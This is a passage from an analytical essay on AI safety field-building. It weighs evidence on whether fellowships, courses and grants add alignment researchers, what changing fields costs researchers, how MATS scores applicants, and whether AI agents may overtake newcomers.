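The table also assumes that every approach works in the end. Several people who replied to Soares thought that most approaches fail and that nobody can tell which until someone tries them. In that case, trying more approaches raises the chance that at least one works. If each has an independent 2% chance, ten approaches give an 18% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 64%. Soares would agree with some of this. He considers it healthy for researchers to spread out, and he accepts that new people shorten the expected time at least a little because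 paths differ in length.

These calculations are about the number of approaches, but most training programmes mainly add people to existing approaches, because fellows usually choose from projects that mentors propose. Soares guesses that such assistants can at most roughly double a leader's pace. His argument is therefore a reason to prefer recruits who bring their own ideas, for example from economics or complexity theory.

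This argument has less force against experimental work. Ten fellows can test ten training methods in one summer, and if one works, everybody can use it. Some of Soares's critics also blamed the field's habits. Journals tend to reject work that ignores earlier results, while alignment researchers who publish on forums can win praise for reinventing an idea in their own terms. If habits are part of the problem, more contact with universities might help researchers build on one another's work.

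### Some of the people trained make AI more capable

People who know how to train a neural network and examine its internal activity can use those skills to make AI more capable as well as safer, and companies pay well for capability work. A programme meant to train alignment researchers may therefore also supply capability researchers.

Defenders of MATS have answered that a training programme can help safety even if half its graduates go into capabilities research. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme trains 1,000 people and half go to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to 7 to 1. Each new person makes more difference in safety because it is the smaller field.

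However, the ratio is a very lenient test, because a programme that few people would call a success could still pass it. If a programme sent 900 recruits into capability work and 100 into safety, the totals would be 10,900 and 1,100, and the ratio would improve slightly, to 9.9 to 1.

The arithmetic assumes that the ratio between the two groups matters but the absolute speed of capability work does not. This is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away, alignment would take 12 years, and both kinds of work speed up in proportion to the number of people. If 500 people join each side, increasing the capability workforce by 5% and the alignment workforce by 50%, dangerous AI is about 9.5 years away (10/1.05) and alignment takes 8 years (12/1.5), so alignment is ready in time instead of two years late.

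But suppose that, for the reasons Soares gives, adding people cannot shorten 11 of the 12 years. The 500 new safety researchers then save a third of the remaining year, or four months, while the 500 new capability researchers bring dangerous AI forward by nearly six months. Alignment, already two years late, would be slightly later, even though the ratio of capability to safety researchers has improved from 10:1 to 7:1. The same applies to other preparations that take time however many people work on alignment, such as negotiating a treaty.

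Real programmes seem to do much better than an even split. In one survey of MATS alumni, 49% worked on alignment or control, 29% did independent alignment research, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. Someone from MATS later put the ratio of safety jobs to capability jobs among alumni at 8 to 1. If 900 people divided that way, 800 would work on safety and 100 on capabilities. Even in the pessimistic example, they would save about five months of alignment work and bring dangerous AI forward by about five weeks.

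The sizes of the two groups also matter. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, gives a rough guess of 100,000 capability researchers and 300 alignment researchers. Adding 500 people to the capability group would enlarge it by only 0.5%. But that figure covers machine learning research in general, and graduates of a selective programme are probably more likely than most researchers to join one of the few companies that set the pace of progress. If only 2,000 people set that pace, adding 500 would increase their number by 25%.

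Alignment research may itself speed up AI, so counting jobs cannot settle the matter. Even a researcher who never leaves alignment could bring dangerous AI closer. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. It predicts that a real science of AI would make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Reward modelling, for example, began as alignment research and helped turn language models into products.

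One critic of field-building loosely counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results, and wrote that if those count, its effect so far has probably been strongly negative. Defenders replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it for the movement that takes catastrophic risk seriously, without which the world would face the same technology less prepared. They also argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest that future programmes can do little to speed it up. This second argument is the relevant one for a funder deciding whether to pay for another fellowship. It is fairly convincing that adding more researchers would do little to speed up AI, but less convincing about their research results, which can spread to every company at once.

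A participant in the same discussion proposed judging programmes by where their graduates end up. On this view, a programme is probably harmful if it mostly sends people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and probably good if it puts people in positions to help others understand the situation. By that standard, a grant to a university economist looks safer than a fellowship that often leads to a job at an AI company.

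### AI may overtake newcomers before they can contribute

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a task much like a typical fellowship project. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattering a user's opinions, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received its scores, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

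Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

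The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading companies might have done better. They also found that agents given a human idea to start from did no better than those that chose their own direction, which is harder to explain by the uneven conditions.

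All of this depends on having a good test to optimise. Much of alignment has no such test, especially where the question is how future systems will behave. Without one, someone has to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and AI models are much weaker at that. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score again. They then asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the researchers had a strong preference. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

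The 77% makes the researchers' own judgement look better than it was. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and filtering, so the final figure applies to relatively clear cases. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had also done very little thinking. Either might improve with more time.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The models identified the topics researchers went on to study but rarely the specific approaches. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they rated the proposals furthest below the papers on likelihood of success. This weakness matters more as experiments become cheaper. Ho, Liu and colleagues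 (2026) warn that agents that cannot reliably reject unsound ideas may carry out flawed research on a larger scale.

These results are discouraging for junior recruits. They support the employers who told Teichman that they would soon need fewer people to carry out experiments and more who could choose the right ones. Senior recruits from other fields are better placed, but they would still have to learn which alignment problems matter, and Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers' judgement. MATS already looks for good research judgement in less experienced people. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants for the MATS summer 2026 fellowship took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction.

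A field cannot recruit only senior people for long, though. Researchers learn to judge experiments partly by running them and finding out why they fail. If employers hand that work to agents, fewer people will acquire the judgement that agents lack, and the shortage of mentors will get worse. But agents might also speed up this learning, since a newcomer who can try 150 methods in two days sees many more failures than one who can try three in a summer. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

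Supporters of recruitment, including one in the discussion of Bergal's essay, reply that some newcomers do useful work within a year. The sceptic in that exchange expected AI to surpass the best human experts around 2028. If that forecast is right, someone who enters in early 2027 would still have little time left, but if it is ten years too early, a year of training would take up little of the time available. The supporter accepted that the objection counts against programmes for secondary-school pupils.

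Others in that discussion thought that technical research was the wrong measure. One argued that people in AI safety do the most good by helping others understand the risks and what to do about them. The sceptic agreed that their own objection applies much less to policy and communications, but also expected that people who know little about AI safety would soon be unable to justify a job managing AI agents, since another agent could do it.

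The two August studies themselves offer some evidence for the supporters' view. Their first authors, Chen and Baig, both did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They are hardly typical fellows, but they contributed a way to find out what AI researchers can and cannot do, and the agents in Chen's study could start only after people had chosen the failures and built the tests.

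## What it costs a researcher to change fields

Researchers who change fields can lose the benefit of twenty years spent learning which questions in their subject are worth asking, and a stipend can only replace a few months' income. Economists who study science have tried to measure how much researchers lose when they move away from what they know, and most of their estimates are large. Two of the three best-known studies cover only the life sciences, which are far older and bigger than alignment, so not all of their findings apply to it.

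### Papers far from their authors' earlier work

In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill and colleagues compared millions of papers and patents with the same people's earlier work. They scored each paper by how much the mix of journals it cited differed from the mix in the author's papers of the previous three years. A score of 0 means the author cited the same journals in the same proportions, and a score of 1 means no overlap. They then checked how often a paper became a hit, defined as being among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

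The papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the most distant papers. Hill and colleagues found this penalty in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers may change direction because their work is going badly, which would make the change look more harmful than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied unexpected events that pushed researchers out of one area or pulled them into another. COVID-19 is the closest of these to alignment, because it created an urgent new subject with few specialists and drew in people from across science. Researchers who moved further from their earlier work to study it also faced a substantial penalty.

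The penalty is probably smaller for many people who enter alignment, because they compete with hardly anyone who has spent decades in the field, as newcomers to older fields must. The measure also depends on what people cite. A physicist who uses statistical mechanics to study neural networks will go on citing physics journals, so the move counts as fairly short. Dropping physics to learn to red-team language models counts as a much longer move. The comparison covers only the previous three years, so a newcomer's fourth or fifth alignment paper no longer counts as a large pivot. The study therefore provides more evidence about the first papers after a move than about the rest of a career.

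### The price of redirecting scientists

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics. It also issues calls for proposals on narrow topics it chooses, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for each. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

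Myers measured how similar each scientist's publications were to the aims of each funding call, and recorded who applied. If scientists regularly pass up large grants because the topic is slightly outside their usual work, changing topics must be hard for them. The model also accounted for how many competitors each scientist could expect, since a large grant is less attractive when many others apply.

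Scientists' choice of projects depended far more on similarity to their earlier work than on money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. Myers estimated that scientists would need four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year.

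One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. All three are still virology, and much closer to the Zika trial than alignment is to physics. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work would cost about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

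Myers also checked whether the money had a lasting effect. Unrelated limits on the NIH's budget gave some applicants with equally good proposals different chances of winning, so Myers could compare winners with similar losers. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Judging by this result, the Alignment Project's grants of 6 to 24 months are unlikely to turn many professors into permanent alignment researchers.

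These prices are for grant money, though, and much of it pays for things that alignment researchers don't need. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, while a complexity theorist can start on a new problem without buying any equipment. The NIH also issues some of its calls for applications to fill gaps in its portfolio, so the prices may be higher partly because scientists already found those topics unattractive.

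Myers's $4 million estimate is for moving scientists in general, but a small field can start with those who already want to move. The Alignment Project drew over 800 applications with awards that averaged £450,000, far below $4 million. Some applicants were already doing similar work and others probably described their usual research in new terms, but this is unlikely to be true of all of them. The $4 million is a better guide to what a funder would pay for a particular leading researcher who has no interest in the subject.

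Redirecting scientists is expensive even within biomedicine, but it may still be a good investment, because Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants. Myers was also surprised that major funders gave virtually no money explicitly for the change of direction, as opposed to the research that follows. AI safety is ahead of most of science here, since Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund have both paid people to retrain.

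### Outsiders who enter after a leader dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) presents a much more favorable picture of changing fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that groups papers by content, they identified the small subfields in which each scientist had worked and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

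After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and non-collaborators published more, by 8.6% on average in Azoulay and colleagues' 2015 working paper. Azoulay and colleagues had expected competitors within the subfield to take over, but the newcomers came mostly from other fields, drew on a different literature, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

This seems to contradict the pivot penalty because the two studies count different things. Azoulay and colleagues looked at papers that outsiders published in a subfield, which leaves out anyone who tried to enter and failed. According to a summary of the Azoulay working paper, the outsiders often tackled mainstream questions in the subfield with ideas from elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly asks complexity theorists and economists to apply the tools they already have to new questions.

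Outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, who rarely seem to have used their control over money or journals to block anyone. Fewer outsiders came in where the stars' close collaborators survived in positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. There were signs that fewer also entered subfields with tightly knit networks or a narrow set of techniques.

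Alignment has no leader with the standing of these scientists, who had published an average of 138 papers each, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. But alignment is tightly knit. Employers trust recommendations from colleagues they know, a few dozen grantmakers distribute most of the money, and much of the literature is on forums that outsiders don't read. If the life sciences are any guide, some good outsiders decide not to enter a community like this, and surveys of applicants will miss them because they never apply.

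### How MATS scored outside experience

Those who do apply have to show that their experience counts. For its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS reduced this to a number. On the track for experimental research, language models scored each applicant's materials, and MATS combined the scores as follows:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

The technical score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Before adding up the scores, MATS multiplied each applicant's research skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

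Suppose a physicist competes with a machine learning student, with these invented scores out of 10.

| | Physicist | Machine learning student |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 9 | 6 |
| Machine learning engineering | 4 | 7 |
| Software engineering | 6 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 5 |
| Soft skills | 7 | 7 |

The student's experience is direct. The technical score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, and the total is

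0.50 × 6 + 0.35 × 6.6 + 0.15 × 7 = 6.36.

The physicist's technical score is 5.8. If MATS treats her experience as distant, her total is

0.50 × 9 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 5.8 + 0.15 × 7 = 5.78,

and she ranks below the student despite being much the better researcher. If MATS treats her experience as adjacent, she gets 6.91 and ranks above the student. The multiplier depends on which mentors' work an applicant wants to join, so a physicist would do well to look for a mentor who uses physics.

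The designers of this formula chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, an unsigned analysis, later tested them on 480 applicants who had reached the final stage, 65 of whom mentors had ranked. The formula gave a randomly chosen ranked applicant a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 67% of the time, whereas chance would give 50%. The analysis then tried multipliers from 0.7 to 1.0 for adjacent experience and from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience, but the best combination improved the result by less than one percentage point. It concluded that the existing multipliers were essentially optimal.

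The data are consistent with the multipliers but provide little support for them. With only 65 ranked applicants, the 95% confidence interval around the 67% runs from 60% to 74%, so the data can't distinguish between multipliers that differ by a point. The analysis included no value above 0.7 for distant experience. The same formula also decided who reached the final stage, so the test leaves out many of the outsiders it marked down most. The test also measures whether mentors wanted an applicant, which may differ from whether the applicant would have done good research.

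The other weights may matter more to outsiders. When the analysis fitted them to the data, mathematics rose from 7% of the total to 23%, and machine learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. With these weights, the physicist scores 6.64 even if her experience is distant, and the student only 5.96. The success rate rose from 67% to 71%, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and weights fitted to one set of applicants will usually do better on that set than on the next. The zero for engineering may also be an artefact of the earlier screening, because applicants with weak engineering scores had to be strong in other ways to get through, which would make engineering look useless among those who did. The result is still a reason to check whether the formula undervalues mathematicians and physicists.

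### An engineer considers a sabbatical

Some people give up a salary before they know how an employer will judge them. In October 2025 Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, posted a model of this decision, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety.

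Four quantities matter. Let *c* be what a year without work costs her, *a* the number of jobs she can apply for in a year, *G* the yearly gain if she gets one, and *r* the rate at which she discounts the future. If each application succeeds with probability *p*, a year of searching produces *ap* offers on average. A gain of *G* every year from then on is worth *G*/*r* today. The search is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

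*ap* × *G*/*r* > *c*, which means *p* > *cr*/(*aG*).

The result does not depend on the length of the sabbatical. Every month of searching has the same expected gain and the same cost, so if one month is worthwhile, six months are too.

MacKinlay assumes that a failed six months costs Alice $25,000, or $50,000 a year (*c*). With 24 applications a year (*a*) and a discount rate of one third (*r*), *cr*/*a* is $694, which the essay rounds to $690. The chance of success multiplied by the yearly gain must be at least that much.

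The gain is harder to estimate. The new job would leave Alice $78,000 a year worse off, counting lower pay and the donations she could no longer make, so it must do at least that much good before she gains anything. MacKinlay measures the good a job does by the dollars of donations needed to achieve the same amount. The next table shows how the break-even chance changes with that figure.

| Value of the job's impact per year | Yearly gain | Break-even chance per application | Chance of an offer in six months at that rate |
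|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $2,000 | 35% | 98% |
| $100,000 | $22,000 | 3.2% | 32% |
| $150,000 | $72,000 | 1.0% | 11% |
| $200,000 | $122,000 | 0.6% | 7% |

If Alice values the job's impact at $100,000, she can reasonably change fields with a one-in-three chance of an offer, but at $80,000 she should do it only if an offer is practically certain. Few people could say which figure is more accurate, yet the decision depends almost entirely on it.

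The 3.2% also depends on how soon Alice expects AI to make the job pointless. A discount rate of one third roughly corresponds to a horizon of three years. If she expects it within a year, the rate is about 1 and the 3.2% becomes 9.5%. With a horizon of ten years, the 3.2% falls to about 1%.

The cost of $50,000 a year looks too low. Alice donates $18,000, so she must earn about $180,000, which she would give up entirely during an unpaid sabbatical. With *c* at $180,000, the break-even chance rises from 3.2% to 11.4%, and she would need about a 74% chance of an offer within six months. The model also assumes that she can return to her old job if she fails and that she doesn't mind risk, and both assumptions make the sabbatical look more worthwhile.

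MacKinlay points out that treating each application as an independent draw is also optimistic. Suppose that half of the people in Alice's position have a 6.3% chance with every application and the other half have no chance. The average is still about 3.2%, but the chance of an offer within six months drops from 32% to 27%, because applying more times doesn't help the second group. Alice doesn't know which group she is in, but she can find out at little expense by applying for a few jobs, or for a grant to cover the transition, before she resigns. MacKinlay's advice to anyone refused such a grant is "don't quit your current job". If she was willing to lose $25,000, she could instead donate it to an AI safety organisation and be sure that it did some good.

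Other people change fields gradually. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months in which Marais, a freelance web designer, treated paid work as a side project. Marais redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses, went to events and followed the advice of two careers services, and ended the period with promising leads but no contract. Marais is not a researcher, but the path is familiar to many researchers. A commenter had seen experienced people spend months attempting the transition and then leave for other sectors, and asked whether the field was selecting for people who could afford a long period of uncertainty. Marais wondered whether this might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a small number of donors.

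Being able to go without income for a year has very little to do with research ability. It probably has more to do with age, savings and whether someone has children, and requiring it counts against the experienced people employers say they need. A third participant suggested short paid contracts, which would cost the candidate less and let the employer see their work before committing. Someone in Alice's position could do a small contract in the evenings, which looks much better than a sabbatical.

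### How many people should try

A gamble that is right for Alice may be wrong for the field, or the other way round. MacKinlay's model of the whole field leaves out her lost wages, because they are a loss to her and not to AI safety. It does count the $9,000 she would have donated over six months and any good she was doing in her old job. MacKinlay sets the value of that good at zero, which may be fair for a software engineer but would be wrong for a cancer researcher.

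The number of jobs is fixed and employers always hire the best applicants, so each additional applicant means one more failed attempt but a slightly better group of hires. The failed attempt loses $9,000 once, while the better group does more good every year. At a discount rate of one third, $9,000 today is equivalent to $3,000 a year, so the pool of applicants should grow until another applicant adds less than $3,000 a year to the value of the hires' work.

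How soon that happens depends on how ability is distributed. Suppose there are 24 jobs a year and the average applicant would do $100,000 of good a year in one of them. In the first of MacKinlay's two cases, applicants differ but nobody is extraordinary (technically, an exponential distribution, which has a light tail). A new applicant to a pool of *K* people gets a job with probability of about 24/*K*. Those who succeed are better than the person they displace by $100,000 on average, however large the pool is, because a larger pool improves the winners and the runners-up equally. The new applicant therefore adds about

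24/*K* × $100,000

a year. This is $10,000 in a pool of 240 and $3,000 in a pool of 800, so 800 is the best size.

In the other case, a few applicants are vastly better than the rest. MacKinlay models this with a Fréchet distribution, which has a heavy tail. The lower its shape parameter, the heavier the tail and the more extreme the best candidates. Getting hired from a large pool is then a sign that someone may be one of these rare people, and the gap between the person hired and the person displaced grows with the pool. The chance of getting a job still falls as more people apply, but the growing gap partly offsets this.

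In every row of the table below, one more applicant in a pool of 240 adds $10,000 a year, so the rows differ only because of the tail.

| Distribution of ability | What another applicant adds if the pool grows fourfold | Best size of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A quarter as much | 800 |
| Fréchet, shape 2 | Half as much | about 2,700 |
| Fréchet, shape 1.5 | 63% as much | about 8,900 |
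| Fréchet, shape 1.25 | 76% as much | about 99,000 |

With the same jobs and the same harm to those who fail, the best number of candidates can be 800 or nearly 100,000, depending on how much researchers differ in ability. Someone who thinks most competent researchers are roughly interchangeable should want careers advisers to discourage a lot of people, while someone who thinks progress depends on a few exceptional minds should want them to encourage almost everyone, even though thousands would be disappointed.

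MacKinlay concludes that in the heavy-tailed case far too many people would apply, even if they understood all this. In one example, the best number of applicants was about 30,000, but people would keep applying until there were over 400,000. A revision lowered these figures to about 11,600 and 178,000. MacKinlay argues that this happens because another application is worthwhile for Alice if her expected gain is only $690, while the field loses $18,000 in donations for each year that someone like her spends searching.

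This compares one application with a year, treating the chance of success per application as the chance over the whole sabbatical, in which Alice would make 12 applications. Over six months, failure costs her $25,000 and the field $9,000. Someone who counted only the good they would add, and subtracted their own losses, would therefore give up sooner than is best for the field. There may still be too many applicants, but more likely because people overrate their chances, or credit themselves with everything they would achieve in a job when the runner-up would have achieved most of it.

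Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is in AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues describe publications, funding and citations in science generally as extremely skewed, which suggests a heavy tail. The gap that 80,000 Hours reports between employers' first and second choices is also consistent with one. Citations exaggerate differences in ability, since papers that are already well known attract more of them, but a light tail still seems less likely than a heavy one in research.

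A large pool is useful only if employers can find the exceptional people in it, and in the model they always can. At MATS, the formula placed an applicant ranked by mentors above an unranked one only 67% of the time, and mentors' rankings are themselves an imperfect guide to who will do good research. If selection is this noisy, a brilliant outsider may well lose to a familiar kind of candidate, and attracting ten times as many applicants will do much less good than the table indicates. Better selection might then help more than a larger pool. MATS had about 18 applicants per offer in summer 2026, well below the 33 per job that even the light-tailed example allows, though few of those applicants probably quit a job to apply.

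## Whether summer schools, workshops and fellowships change careers

Programmes can fairly easily count how many of their graduates go on to work in AI safety. To know how many careers they changed, they would also have to know what those graduates would have done otherwise, and so far they have mostly tried to find this out by asking the graduates themselves.

### What people in the field credit

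Coefficient Giving's field-building team ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to check whether its own grants had worked. Asya Bergal gives the main results of the second in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents worked on AI or other global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and some promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name the four things that had mattered most to their current career path. They had no list to choose from, so they could give answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

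Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table lists the four most common answers and then some of the training programmes.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
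| Redwood's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| ESPR, a summer programme for teenagers | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The training programmes do badly in this survey, but it mainly covers influences from 2020 to 2022. MATS only began in late 2021, so few respondents could have been through it. The survey is better evidence of how people entered the field in those years than of what works now, and Bergal warns against treating it as up to date.

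The 60% is probably too high. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and people who knew Coefficient Giving was asking may have thought first of things it had funded. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

The survey covered people who had entered the field or were close to it, so it left out those who went to the same student groups and conferences and then chose other careers. No correction can make up for their absence. The 82 respondents who named a university group would be 8% of the people who had passed through such groups if there were 1,000 of them, but 0.4% if there were 20,000, and the survey is equally consistent with both. It also omits anyone whom a group put off the subject.

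Asking for four influences also means that several programmes can count the same career as a success, as three organisations could with Neel Nanda's. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about reading Yudkowsky's fiction at 14, attending ESPR at 17 or 18, joining the effective altruism group at Cambridge, and having a call with 80,000 Hours. Nanda still came close to accepting a job at a trading firm, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic.

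Some of the people Bergal asked thought programmes had affected when they entered the field more than whether they did. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, would probably have entered it anyway, but credits a grant and a fellowship with making him useful much sooner. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to enter perhaps six months earlier.

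### Where the graduates go

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, who had finished by summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were working on alignment. That figure includes the 29% who did research independently, some with little security. One had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another had a postdoctoral job on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in the evenings and at weekends.

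The survey's 72 replies were a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 56 worked on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it. But MATS's later figure of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026 makes a share near 36% hard to believe, even though that figure also covers security work.

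*Where do AI safety fellows go* found a similar result in a broader count. It collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, PIBBSS and several in AI governance, and found that around 80% of them were still working in AI safety. It used AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who qualified, and called the result "directional". The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, because many people don't mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who have left AI safety have less reason to mention one, so the 80% is probably somewhat high.

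The same profiles show that 11% of all fellows, and 20% of ERA fellows, did another fellowship afterwards. Adding up the placement figures of different programmes would therefore count some people twice.

The available figures for ARENA end on the last day of the course. ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before and after its January 2026 round. By the end, four were applying for specific jobs, and one of them said the opportunity had come directly from the course. Another 24 were applying or planned to. Participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career rose only from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, evidently because most had made up their minds before they arrived. They gained more in skill, with their confidence in interpretability rising from 3.7 to 7.0. They estimated that learning the four-week course's material alone would have taken them about nine weeks.

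No comparable figures seem to exist for the summer schools or the Iliad conference. A few people named ESPR in the 2023 survey, but the rest of the evidence that summer schools change careers is anecdotal.

None of these programmes reports outcomes separately for people who came from other disciplines, either. MATS asked alumni for their highest degree but did not report results by subject. ARENA's participants included seven software engineers and seven current or recent doctoral students, but nobody has published each group's outcomes. *Where do AI safety fellows go* lists the effect of academic background as an open question. Funders have only individual cases to show whether fellowships work for physicists or neuroscientists. One doctoral student in the MATS survey said the fellowship had slightly strained relations with a supervisor because it was completely unrelated to the doctorate.

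### How 80% can mean 5 careers or 60

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them work in AI safety two years later. The number of careers the fellowship changed is 80 minus the number who would have been working in AI safety anyway. The last column of the next table also allows for competition by assuming that 70% of the jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

| Would have entered anyway | Careers changed | Net gain to the field |
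|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 9 |
| 20 | 60 | 18 |

All three fellowships can advertise a placement rate of 80%. The third changed twelve times as many careers as the first.

Even the first fellowship may be worth paying for if it saves people time. If the 75 who would have entered anyway start a year earlier, the field gains 75 years of work. The five extra people, with ten useful years each, add only 50. AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would make the time saved matter even more, because five people with three useful years left would add only 15. MATS regards speed as its main purpose. But people can start earlier only if employers have jobs for them, so competition for jobs reduces this benefit too.

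The alumni's own answers do not show clearly which row MATS belongs in. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have come without any stipend (MATS then paid $4,800 a month). People that keen seem likely to have tried to enter the field anyway, though they may still have needed a mentor to succeed. 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many chose "possibly". 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

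A second survey, in 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more useful to any employer, whereas a résumé or reference mainly helps someone beat other applicants. That helps the graduate and saves employers some searching, but it need not add anyone to the field. Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS itself treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact. The employment figures are of little use because they place 94% of one cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same people at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap heavily or somebody miscoded them.

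### Two attempts to separate the careers that changed

The most careful published attempt to measure this is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Of 24 alumni who answered a survey, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Arb Research also looked up the publications of all 101 participants in three online camps. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. It then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have published anyway, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101).

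From this, Arb Research estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each. The estimate is based on only eight people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 7.9% runs from about 4% to 15%. Two of Arb Research's directors are alumni of the camp, and one of them, Gavin Leech, said it was pivotal for him. But a colleague did the analysis independently, and the result is so much less favorable to the camp than 71% that bias seems a minor worry.

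Online courses provide a second estimate. BlueDot, which runs several on AI safety, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role. The results of its 2022 alignment course are much more informative. When the course started, 18 of the 342 people admitted were already working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 were. Of the additional 105, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

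Those 20 are 6% of everyone admitted, close to the estimate for AI Safety Camp. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That is far cheaper than a fellowship, and would still be if half of them would have entered the field without the course.

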